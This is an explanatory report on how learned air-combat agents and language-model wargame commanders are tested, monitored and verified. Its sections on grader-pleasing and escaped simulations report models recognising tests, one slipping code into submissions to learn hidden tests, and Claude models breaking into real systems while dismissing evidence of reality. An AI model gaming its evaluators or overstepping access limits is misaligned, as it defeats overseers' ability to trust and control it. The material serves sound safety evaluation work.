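The most public test of neural networks in air combat was DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s, one against one. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the winner, from Heron Systems, also beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. Pope and colleagues' agent came second and beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course, also 5–0.

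These agents had a much narrower job than TacAir-Soar. Pope and colleagues' agent moved the control surfaces and throttle 50 times a second, which TacAir-Soar never did, but it had no mission to plan, no radio and no wingman. The simulator gave it the enemy's exact position and speed. The agent also had no trigger, because having the enemy in the cone counted as a hit. The requirement not to fire without permission therefore did not apply in this contest, and winning gave no evidence about whether an agent could learn to obey it.

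An agent's success in one kind of fight is also weak evidence that it will succeed in others. In another programme, the Air Force Research Laboratory tested seven AI pilots in more than 70 scenarios and scored them on 11 measures, including how often they shot down aircraft on their own side. *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot*, a summary by Aptima, the contractor that led the work, reports that each pilot did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and that none was best in all of them.

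DARPA next put agents into the X-62A, with pilots on board to take over if necessary. In 2023 an agent flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In May 2024 the agent-flown aircraft carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued another jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). But these agents still had what DARPA's programme manager, James Valpiani, later called "perfect" information. He told Aerospace America that they had worked with simulations, not live sensors.

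*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent on the X-62A used a real infrared sensor to intercept aircraft, completing 27 intercepts in eight flights. It is unclear from the announcement whether this agent had learned its tactics or followed written ones, and "AI-controlled" could describe either. Lockheed Martin had announced in February that another agent flew missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same aircraft, and Army Recognition reported that this one had trained in simulation.

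In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent had flown an F-16 from the regular fleet, fitted with equipment that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA had trained its agents through thousands of hours of simulation and plans to take them through roughly the same stages as a new pilot, from dogfights to longer-range fights, then two against two and four against four. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights between AI-flown fighters as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step.

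TacAir-Soar was flying long-range simulated missions with wingmen in the 1990s. Its developers could get the tactics from pilots, who can explain when they would commit to an intercept. Pilots would find it much harder to write down how far to move the stick 50 times a second, and learning had its clearest advantage in this kind of control. As learned agents take on longer missions, they will need to handle more of the decisions that TacAir-Soar's developers wrote as rules, including when to fire. Valpiani said in DARPA's announcement that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it.

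### Language models as commanders

Language models have brought learned agents into political and strategic games like those RAND automated in the 1980s. A model reads a description of a crisis in English and writes a decision. Its developers trained it mainly on text, not on the game. The requirement not to fire without permission becomes a sentence in its instructions, which any officer can read. But that sentence doesn't control the decision the way a rule's condition does, because the model's weights determine how it responds to it.

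*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in games where eight imaginary countries chose among 27 actions, from waiting to a full nuclear attack, over 14 turns. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The broad pattern of choices was similar, but individual actions differed significantly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the models' actions. With RAND's Ivan, by contrast, a reviewer could check each rule against the description of the leader.

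*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model ever gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have given the wrong impression.

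Twenty-one games is a small sample, and stronger models have since come out. No people played the same games, so the results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. RAND's analysts had no human comparison either, but they could find the rule behind a decision and change it. Payne could read the reasons the models wrote down, but these are useful only to the extent that they were the real reasons.

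In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by the company Scale AI to combine language models with simulations and wargames for military planners.

A language model can also write rules or a behaviour tree for a simulated pilot, which then flies without the model. Experts could read the result before the first flight, and a static checker could search it for conflicts and gaps. The model could also give a reason for each condition, but a reviewer would have to judge that reason on its merits, because a model can write a plausible reason for a bad rule as easily as for a good one.

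## Do tests, expert judgement and outside limits still work on learned agents?

Evaluators can fly a learned agent through test missions, ask pilots to judge it and block forbidden commands without reading its weights. They could do the same with TacAir-Soar, but its developers could also inspect its rules when a test or an expert missed something. With a neural network, evaluators depend much more on these outside checks.

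### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent flies n test missions and never fires without permission. If its true chance of doing so on each mission is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually quote the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 722 missions without an unpermitted shot, the chance of one in any given mission (p) could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, an organiser who then used the agent for 10,000 missions might see around 40 unpermitted shots.

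Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. A simulator can run that many, but a test aircraft can't. The X-62A made 21 test flights for DARPA's dogfighting programme between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 13% per flight. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but officials would not tell Breaking Defense (2024) how many fights it won. Simulated missions can make up for the small number of flights only if the simulator is accurate. After the first live flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

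The formula also assumes that the test missions are independent and resemble the ones the agent will fly later. If the agent had permission to fire in all 722 test missions, the tests don't show what it does without permission. This was also true of rule-based agents, but a tester could look up the conditions in TacAir-Soar's rules and design missions that varied each one. A learned agent has no such list of conditions, so the tester has to guess which changes matter.

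A learned agent's clean test record also goes out of date sooner. When a developer corrected one of TacAir-Soar's rules, the others stayed the same, so testers could concentrate on missions where the new rule might fire. Retraining a network can change all of its weights, so the old record strictly describes a different agent. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes a team that updates the X-62A's agents with flight data and flies them again within hours, which is enough time to run a new batch of simulated missions but not to make another 21 flights.

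### Opponents that search for weaknesses

A more demanding test is to train a second agent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat the first. The best-known examples come from Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes adversarial policies that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a leading Go program. Human amateurs could easily beat these policies. The policies beat KataGo by getting it to make serious blunders, and the most reliable method was to get it to form a ring of stones and then capture the ring.

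Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of fixing this:

| Defence | Against the attacks it had trained on | Against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practise from positions that contain the attack | Never lost to the original attacker | Lost 92% of games to an attacker that needed 8% as much computation as the defence |
| Alternate between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 81% of games to an attacker that needed under 5% as much computation as the defender |
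| Use a different type of neural network | No such training | Still lost to ring attacks |

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to recognise and defend against. Tseng and colleagues suspect the underlying cause is self-play, in which a program practises against itself and so rarely meets an opponent that plays badly in an unusual way.

Trainee pilots in the early 1990s exploited weaknesses in rule-based agents too, but developers can repair those weaknesses more thoroughly than they can repair a learned agent's. If a rule-based pilot ignores enemies behind it, a developer can write a rule that covers every enemy behind the aircraft. KataGo's developers could only supply examples of the ring attack, and the program seems to have learned something much narrower than a human player would learn from the same examples.

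Later work has found similar problems in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that trained opponents eventually beat every agent tested in the fighting game Street Fighter. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and timing low kicks well. Agents trained with methods designed for two players were harder to exploit, but could still be beaten.

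*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that agents did much worse in games such as a simplified form of poker when some of their usual moves were removed. Removing moves at random during training helped only modestly. A simulated pilot would face a comparable problem if a missile failed to launch. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in the strategy game StarCraft II, retraining an agent against its attackers gave little protection once the attackers had retrained and their number had changed.

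None of these studies involved air combat. KataGo's attackers could also query its network on any position, which an enemy without a copy of the agent couldn't do. But evaluators do have a copy, so they can search for weaknesses before an enemy does. If they find none, they have shown only that finding one would take more computation than they used. A failed search is still better evidence than the same number of ordinary missions, because it concentrates on situations where the agent does badly.

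### Asking the same thing more than once

A language model that commands one side in a wargame may handle a crisis well on one run and badly on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this kind of inconsistency by having 18 models answer each of 544 questions six times. Most people can answer these questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that, for example, use different names or reorder the clauses.

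The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four versions right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86%. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a few groups of questions. A tester should repeat each scenario a few times to find the unstable ones, but spend most of the effort on trying more scenarios.

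Smaller, cheaper models can be much less consistent. In the worst case, the share of groups a model solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved every time. This would matter to an organiser who wanted a cheap model to control hundreds of units.

These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the errors involved visual perception, which matters little if a wargame describes the situation in text. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they were consistent across the variants. The study is therefore a good reason to repeat tests, but it doesn't show that a human commander would be more consistent.

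TacAir-Soar used message templates, whereas a language model will accept almost any phrasing of an order. But a controller can't assume that two phrasings of "break off the attack" will have the same effect.

### Passing a test by pleasing the grader

Some learned agents may do well in tests because they have worked out what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, an agent seeking the grader's approval behaves exactly like one following the developers' intentions, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them, even if repeated.

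Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did a coding exercise in which they had to choose between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

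The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model apparently became much more sensitive to the grader's preferences as training continued.

Højmark and colleagues did not use the simpler method of stating the grader's preference in the instructions because they found that models sometimes recognised this as a test and chose what they thought the evaluators wanted to see. Models can also try to find out what tests contain. The researchers cite an evaluation by the independent organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol slipped code into its submissions to get information about the hidden tests it had to pass.

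The experiment used intermediate versions of one family of models on coding tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to wargames. The problem seems much less serious for a network that receives only distances, angles and speeds, because it has little opportunity to learn about a grader. It may still exploit a mistake in its scoring formula. A language model playing a national leader, however, might avoid escalation in every evaluation because it expects evaluators to prefer restraint. Its record would then look the same as that of a model that is restrained regardless of what evaluators prefer.

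### Do experts' biases matter more now?

More than half the officers in Goerger's experiment showed some sign of bias when they rated simulated soldiers. Nobody had designed the soldiers to exploit those biases, but training on human approval can teach an agent to do so without anyone intending it, because the raters' opinions become the reward.

Suppose pilots approve 80% of intercepts that are sound but look untidy, and 90% of those that look crisp but skip the identification step, an omission that is hard to see on a display. With a hand-written agent, the pilots might miss the omission, but their mistake wouldn't make the agent skip the step more often. An agent that learns from their ratings will score better by skipping it, so training will make the error more common. If the same pilots then validate the agent, they will probably approve it.

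Rater bias should therefore matter more for agents of this kind than it did for TacAir-Soar, but there is little direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues argue that a model seeking approval from a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct, but their experiments involved an automated grader, not human experts. Using new experts for the final evaluation would help only if they don't share the first group's blind spots.

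Most of the air-combat agents described above learned from simulated damage or position, so their training didn't reward them for impressing people. Face validation of these agents therefore has roughly the same weaknesses as it had with rule-based agents, plus the difficulty of judging unfamiliar tactics. An unexpected manoeuvre might be a good idea that no pilot has had or a blunder like KataGo's, and the expert may be unable to tell which because there is no author to ask.

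Plans are even harder to judge. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) points out that an operator can check whether a model has correctly identified a tank, but can't know in advance whether a recommended plan will work. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was sound, since the best available plan can fail and a badly reasoned one can succeed. Users then trust a plan largely because it agrees with their own experience, which can reinforce their biases. Pfaff proposes also measuring whether the system makes the battlefield easier to understand, helps staff form plausible explanations and improves their decisions over time. These measures might show whether a system is useful to a headquarters, but someone still has to judge which explanations are plausible.

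Comparing an agent with recordings of people reduces the role of opinion, but behaviour bounding needs named goals, which a neural network doesn't supply. An evaluator could still compare actions alone, for example by checking whether the agent's sideways distance in an intercept stays within the range that pilots use. This makes sense for an agent meant to fly like a person. An agent that has found its own tactics will often go outside the range, and the comparison can't show whether it has found something better or made a mistake. Staying within the range also proves very little if the agent learned by copying those same recordings.

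### Limits that hold whatever the agent has learned

Of the three methods, outside limits carry over best to learned agents, because they never depended on the agent's rules. TacAir-Soar's cockpit interface limited the agent mainly by leaving out commands. Runtime assurance limits an agent more actively, using a separate monitor that checks its commands during flight and overrides those that would lead it to break a limit. In reinforcement learning, researchers often call a filter that blocks unsafe actions a shield.

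The monitor has to act early. An aircraft in a steep dive may be above its minimum altitude and already unable to avoid going below it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62A that deals with this by constantly checking whether there is still a way out. In outline, it works as follows:

1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, which in these tests was a level 180-degree turn.
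2. It finds the smallest safety margin, h, along that predicted path.
3. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the monitor intervenes. When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot has control. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup takes over completely.

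Suppose the pilot wants to roll left towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees per second, and the backup would roll right at 20. If λ is 0.25, the aircraft rolls left at 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 20 = 25 degrees per second. If λ rises to 0.9, it rolls right at 14.

In September 2024, a human pilot tried to exceed the monitor's limits during five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The limits were a minimum and maximum altitude, a boundary on the map and a maximum load of 4 g (four times normal gravity). The monitor passed all 14 tests. The load briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit.

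Singletary and colleagues' proof that the aircraft will stay within its limits holds only if the aircraft behaves like their model, which treats it as a single point and ignores the wind. The flights are encouraging evidence that the model is close enough. But by the formula above, 14 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 19%, and these tests weren't a random sample of flights.

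The flights also didn't involve a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports simulations in which a related monitor supervised a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A. With suitable settings, the monitor prevented collisions and kept the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. Such a monitor works on commands, so it shouldn't matter much whether a person or a network gives them. But a network might give sudden or rapidly changing commands that no pilot would, so the combination needs its own flight tests.

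*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a test of this kind, describes a plan to try the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the network. The script is useful because it can fly straight at a limit that a well-behaved network might never approach. The plan also limited the tests to daytime flights by two aircraft, with no hostile action, and required every scenario to be simulated beforehand.

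A separate monitor makes it easier to change the agent, because evidence about the monitor remains useful when developers retrain the network, while evidence about the network's own behaviour may not. According to Edwards Air Force Base, flight testers historically prohibited machine learning because it was risky and lacked independent control. On the X-62A, safety pilots can disengage the AI, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says the aircraft's automatic safety system made it possible to fly new agents quickly. The April 2026 programme that tested safety rules on the X-62A also put another company's agent on board, according to the U.S. Air Force.

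Runtime assurance works best for limits a computer can calculate, such as altitude. "Never fire without permission" is also easy to enforce if permission reaches the monitor as a reliable signal. "Never fire at a friendly aircraft" is much harder, because the monitor has to identify which aircraft are friendly and may rely on the same faulty sensors as the agent. The monitor also can't mix a missile launch with a safer command, so it has to either allow the launch or block it, and no backup manoeuvre can undo a launch. Other failures, such as neglecting the mission to chase enemy aircraft, may not break any limit.

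### When the simulation had a way out

TacAir-Soar's cockpit gave it no commands for acting outside the simulation. Language models can often run programs or use other general-purpose tools, so the people who set up a test have to block access to the outside world themselves, and in 2026 this isolation failed several times.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they kept trying to complete the exercises.

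In its first report on the incidents, Anthropic had found three, covering six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. A tester who had picked 722 of the runs at random would have had about a 97% chance of missing all six. But when Anthropic recreated parts of the most serious incident, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%. Earlier tests had missed the problem because they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

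The models' behaviour contributed to all four incidents, although proper isolation would have prevented them. Anthropic's first report came close to blaming only the misconfiguration, because the models had repeatedly stated that they believed they were in a simulation. The later assessment found that they had tended to dismiss evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model realised during its test that it was attacking a real system and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

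This problem is awkward to test for because a safe test of what a model does outside a simulation has to be a simulation itself, and a capable model may detect that. In the recreated incidents, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% figure means for real systems.

TacAir-Soar did not distinguish simulated aircraft from real ones, and a developer could search its rules to confirm that none depended on whether the battle was real. A language model may behave differently depending on whether it infers that the battle is real, and repeated wargames may give it good evidence that nobody will get hurt. This is a serious concern if a military organisation later connects the same model to real forces.

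The practical lesson is to enforce the boundary with something that works whatever the model believes, and to test that boundary separately from the model. When the Navy's simulated aircraft misbehaved in early tests, developers sent commands directly to the flight model, bypassing the agent. Before putting a model in a test environment, an evaluator could similarly check whether a program there can reach the internet. Monitors can also help. Anthropic found that its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the actions as causing no real harm. Experts can make a similar mistake when they explain away a simulated pilot's errors.

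### What the Pentagon's guidance keeps

The Pentagon's general instruction on simulations applies to learned agents as it does to any other model, with the same sequence of verification, validation and accreditation for a stated use. For real weapons, the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems called more specifically for realistic testing against adaptive adversaries who use practicable countermeasures. Testers can use adversarial policies for this, and the results from Go suggest that they should train new ones after each repair to the agent.

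Hall and Turner describe how the Navy's aircraft centre applies the general instruction. Its staff rate the evidence for a simulation on ten characteristics, grouped under capability, accuracy and usability. Several of these transfer easily to learned agents, because evaluators can still define the intended use, set pass criteria, compare the results with real data and record which version they tested.

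Other characteristics assume that people can inspect what the developers built. One requires a documented conceptual model, including its assumptions, that adequately represents what the intended use needs. For TacAir-Soar, this could have been a description of its tactics. The developers of a learned agent can document the reward and the training scenarios, but these describe what they hoped the agent would learn. Another requires credible embedded data that people can review and revise. An engineer can compare a missile's drag figures with a reference table, but no such table exists for a network's weights. Reviewing the training data and scenarios is probably the nearest substitute, and it would at least show whether the agent had ever practised without permission to fire.

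The Navy's process also requires more evidence when the risk is higher. Evaluators need a lot if a wrong answer could kill someone, but they may need less if later training would correct the mistake. An unpermitted shot in one mission out of 240 might be tolerable in a simulated opponent, since an instructor can point it out at the debriefing. The same 722 clean missions would be nowhere near enough evidence for an agent that controls a real missile.

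## What can take the place of reading the rules?

People who could read an agent's rules could check them for errors before the agent flew, trace a behaviour to the manual or expert it came from, explain a decision by the rule that caused it, and repair one fault without changing the other rules. All four are hard to do with a neural network, but researchers have found partial substitutes for each.

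### Checking a readable copy of the network

A developer can train a decision tree to imitate a network, then check the tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the target is within 10 kilometres, and each answer leads to another question or to an action. Every path through the tree is in effect an if-then rule, so a program can search the tree for errors much as static checkers searched rule bases.

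Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, gave the name VIPER to their version of this method. It works in rounds:

1. The network plays a game while a program records each situation and the network's action.
2. The program trains a tree on these recordings.
3. The tree plays the game. Its mistakes lead it into situations the network would have avoided, and the program records what the network would have done there.
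4. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new tree and repeats the process. At the end it keeps the best tree.

VIPER also makes the tree concentrate on situations where a bad choice is costly. The weight of a situation s is

weight(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward from that point on, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if the network takes action a first. Suppose the expected total for a simulated pilot is 10 points. Far from any enemy, even the worst action might only lower it to 9, so the weight is 1. With a missile closing in, the worst action might lower it to 0, so the weight is 10.

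The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores at the video game Pong, at a simpler version of Pong and at balancing a pole on a moving cart. For the simpler Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to search for any starting position from which the tree would lose, and found one. After they made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree never loses. This changed the game to suit the policy, which nobody could do for an agent that has to fly a particular aircraft. The proof also required equations for how the ball moves, and there are no such equations for an enemy pilot.

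*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) applied the idea to teams. Farooq and Iqbal trained networks to steer five to seven simulated drones around a grid and exchange coded messages. They then copied each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 questions, or 4,200 in a deeper version. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test situations. A model checker calculated how likely various outcomes were with the trees in control. Of 18 required properties, 16 held, including all five safety properties. For example, the chance of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

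The trees matched the networks this closely only because Farooq and Iqbal had designed 50 features for them to use as inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target. When the trees used the drones' raw inputs instead, agreement was 78.2%. Knowledge engineers did similar work when they chose the terms for an agent's rules.

### The gap between the tree and the network

A proof about a decision tree doesn't automatically apply to the network the tree imitates. If a drone's network and its tree differ on 2.1% of steps, they will differ about four times in a 200-step mission. If the differences were independent, only about 1.4% of missions would have none (0.979^200). Many of the differences may be harmless, but the proof can't show which.

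Farooq and Iqbal therefore also ran the original networks in simulation many times and found that their safety results differed from the trees' by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence, but it has the limits of all testing.

High agreement can also hide the fault an evaluator is looking for. Suppose a network fires whenever a hostile target is in range, with or without permission. In every recorded flight, the controller gives permission just as the target comes into range. A tree could then match the network perfectly by checking for permission instead of range. An evaluator would read the tree, find the permission check and approve an agent that doesn't have one. To avoid this, the developer would have to record flights in which a target is in range but the controller has not given permission.

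A decision tree small enough to read may be a poor copy of the network it imitates. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, copied a network that controls a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, or 99.9% if a match anywhere in the top three choices counts. Larger trees are harder to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the conditions that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but a person can't work through the tree unaided. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes cutting branches off a tree and measuring the reward after each cut, so that a developer can see how much each one lowers the reward.

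The most direct way to close the gap is to discard the network and use the tree as the agent, so that any proof about the tree covers the agent that flies. This works if the tree performs well enough, as it did in Pong, but trees are poor at fine control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree copied from a pole-balancing network. The network held the pole upright, while the tree pushed abruptly one way and then the other, letting the pole rock within a safe range. A tree might therefore be better suited to deciding whether to commit to an intercept than to moving the stick 50 times a second.

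### Proving things about the network itself

Some programs check the network directly, by working out what its output can be for a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network that decides whether to fire. It has two inputs: c, how close the target is, from 0 (far) to 1 (near), and p, a permission signal from 0 to 1. The developers treat any signal of 0.2 or less as no permission. The network calculates:

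h₁ = max(0, c + p)

h₂ = max(0, c − p)

y = h₁ − h₂ − 0.5

It fires if y is above 0. The developers want to prove that it never fires without permission, however close the target is. A simple program would follow the limits on the inputs through each step:

- c is between 0 and 1, and p is between 0 and 0.2, so h₁ is between 0 and 1.2.
- c − p is between −0.2 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1.
- y is therefore between 0 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1.2 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.7.

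The upper limit is above 0, so the program has proved nothing. But y can never actually reach 0.7, because the target would have to be near to make h₁ large and far to make h₂ small. One remedy is to divide the range of c into 20 equal parts and repeat the calculation for each. The upper limit is then −0.05 or lower in every part, which proves the property. Another is to keep the formulas instead of reducing them to numbers. Since h₁ equals c + p and h₂ is at least c − p,

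y ≤ (c + p) − (c − p) − 0.5 = 2p − 0.5 ≤ −0.1

The closeness cancels out, and one line covers every possible distance.

The leading tools combine both remedies. They compete every year on shared problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a round with 25 sets of problems and seven tools that finished, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a real counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won. It carries formulas of this kind through the network and splits the problem when the formulas are too loose.

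The problems included the ACAS Xu networks, which advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. One standard property is that, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that the way is clear. VGGNet-16, an image classifier, is far larger, with about 138 million weights, but the problems involving it covered only small changes to particular images. In general, the larger the network, the narrower the range of inputs a tool can cover.

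Pope and colleagues' dogfighting agent has about 40 times as many neurons in its hidden layer as an ACAS Xu network has in total. Each neuron in an ACAS Xu network can be on or off, so its 300 neurons have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools rule out most of these without trying them, much as static checkers compared rules with each other instead of testing every situation, but they still run out of time on some problems.

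The competition also tests single decisions. The rule "never fire without permission" applies to one decision at a time, so it fits this format well if permission is one of the network's inputs. "Never fly into the ground" is harder to check, because it depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft responds to each. CORA, one of the competing tools, can analyse a network together with the system it controls, but the developer then needs equations for that system too. A language model is harder still to check, because nobody can write down the range of inputs that mean "break off the attack".

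### Can people read the neurons?

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to specify. An expert reading a rule base could also notice a mistake nobody was looking for, and some researchers hope to read neural networks in a similar way.

A neuron produces one number, which is large for some inputs and small for others. If each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, a person could label the neuron. Most researchers came to believe that neurons respond to too many different things for this to work. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

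In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was mostly wrong. Counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons. Cammarata credits better tools and newer models for the difference, and warns that the 90% estimate depends on how many weak responses are included and on what counts as one job.

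Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was 95% accurate, but the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

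Even if all this is right, there are many neurons to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 for each token (a word or part of a word). That is far more than the 6,000 or so rules TacAir-Soar fired in an entire run, so even if every neuron had a label, the whole network could still be as hard to understand as the programs Davis reviewed at RAND.

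These results also come from language and image models, so they don't show whether anyone could label the neurons of an agent that learned to fly using data on distances, angles and speeds.

Two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Some of that work is on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

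### Tracing a behaviour to its source

One of these tools has helped researchers trace a behaviour to its origin. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which uses three copies of the same language model. The first copy produces lists of numbers internally as it reads or writes. The second turns one of these lists into a short text, and the third tries to reconstruct the list from the text alone. Training rewards the second copy for texts that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the numbers.

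An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's texts kept describing the user as really a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data. They found questions that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

A developer who traced a simulated commander's odd behaviour to a numbered Army task did something similar, but learned more from it. From the task, the developer could tell whether the Army had approved the behaviour or the rule had departed from what the Army approved. Training data shows only where a behaviour came from, as with the model's answers in Russian, which nobody at Anthropic had decided it should give.

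The tool is also unreliable. It sometimes invents details, such as a sentence that never appeared in the conversation, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which AI auditors had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Auditors with the tool but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. An evaluator who relied on the tool would therefore still miss the motive in most attempts.

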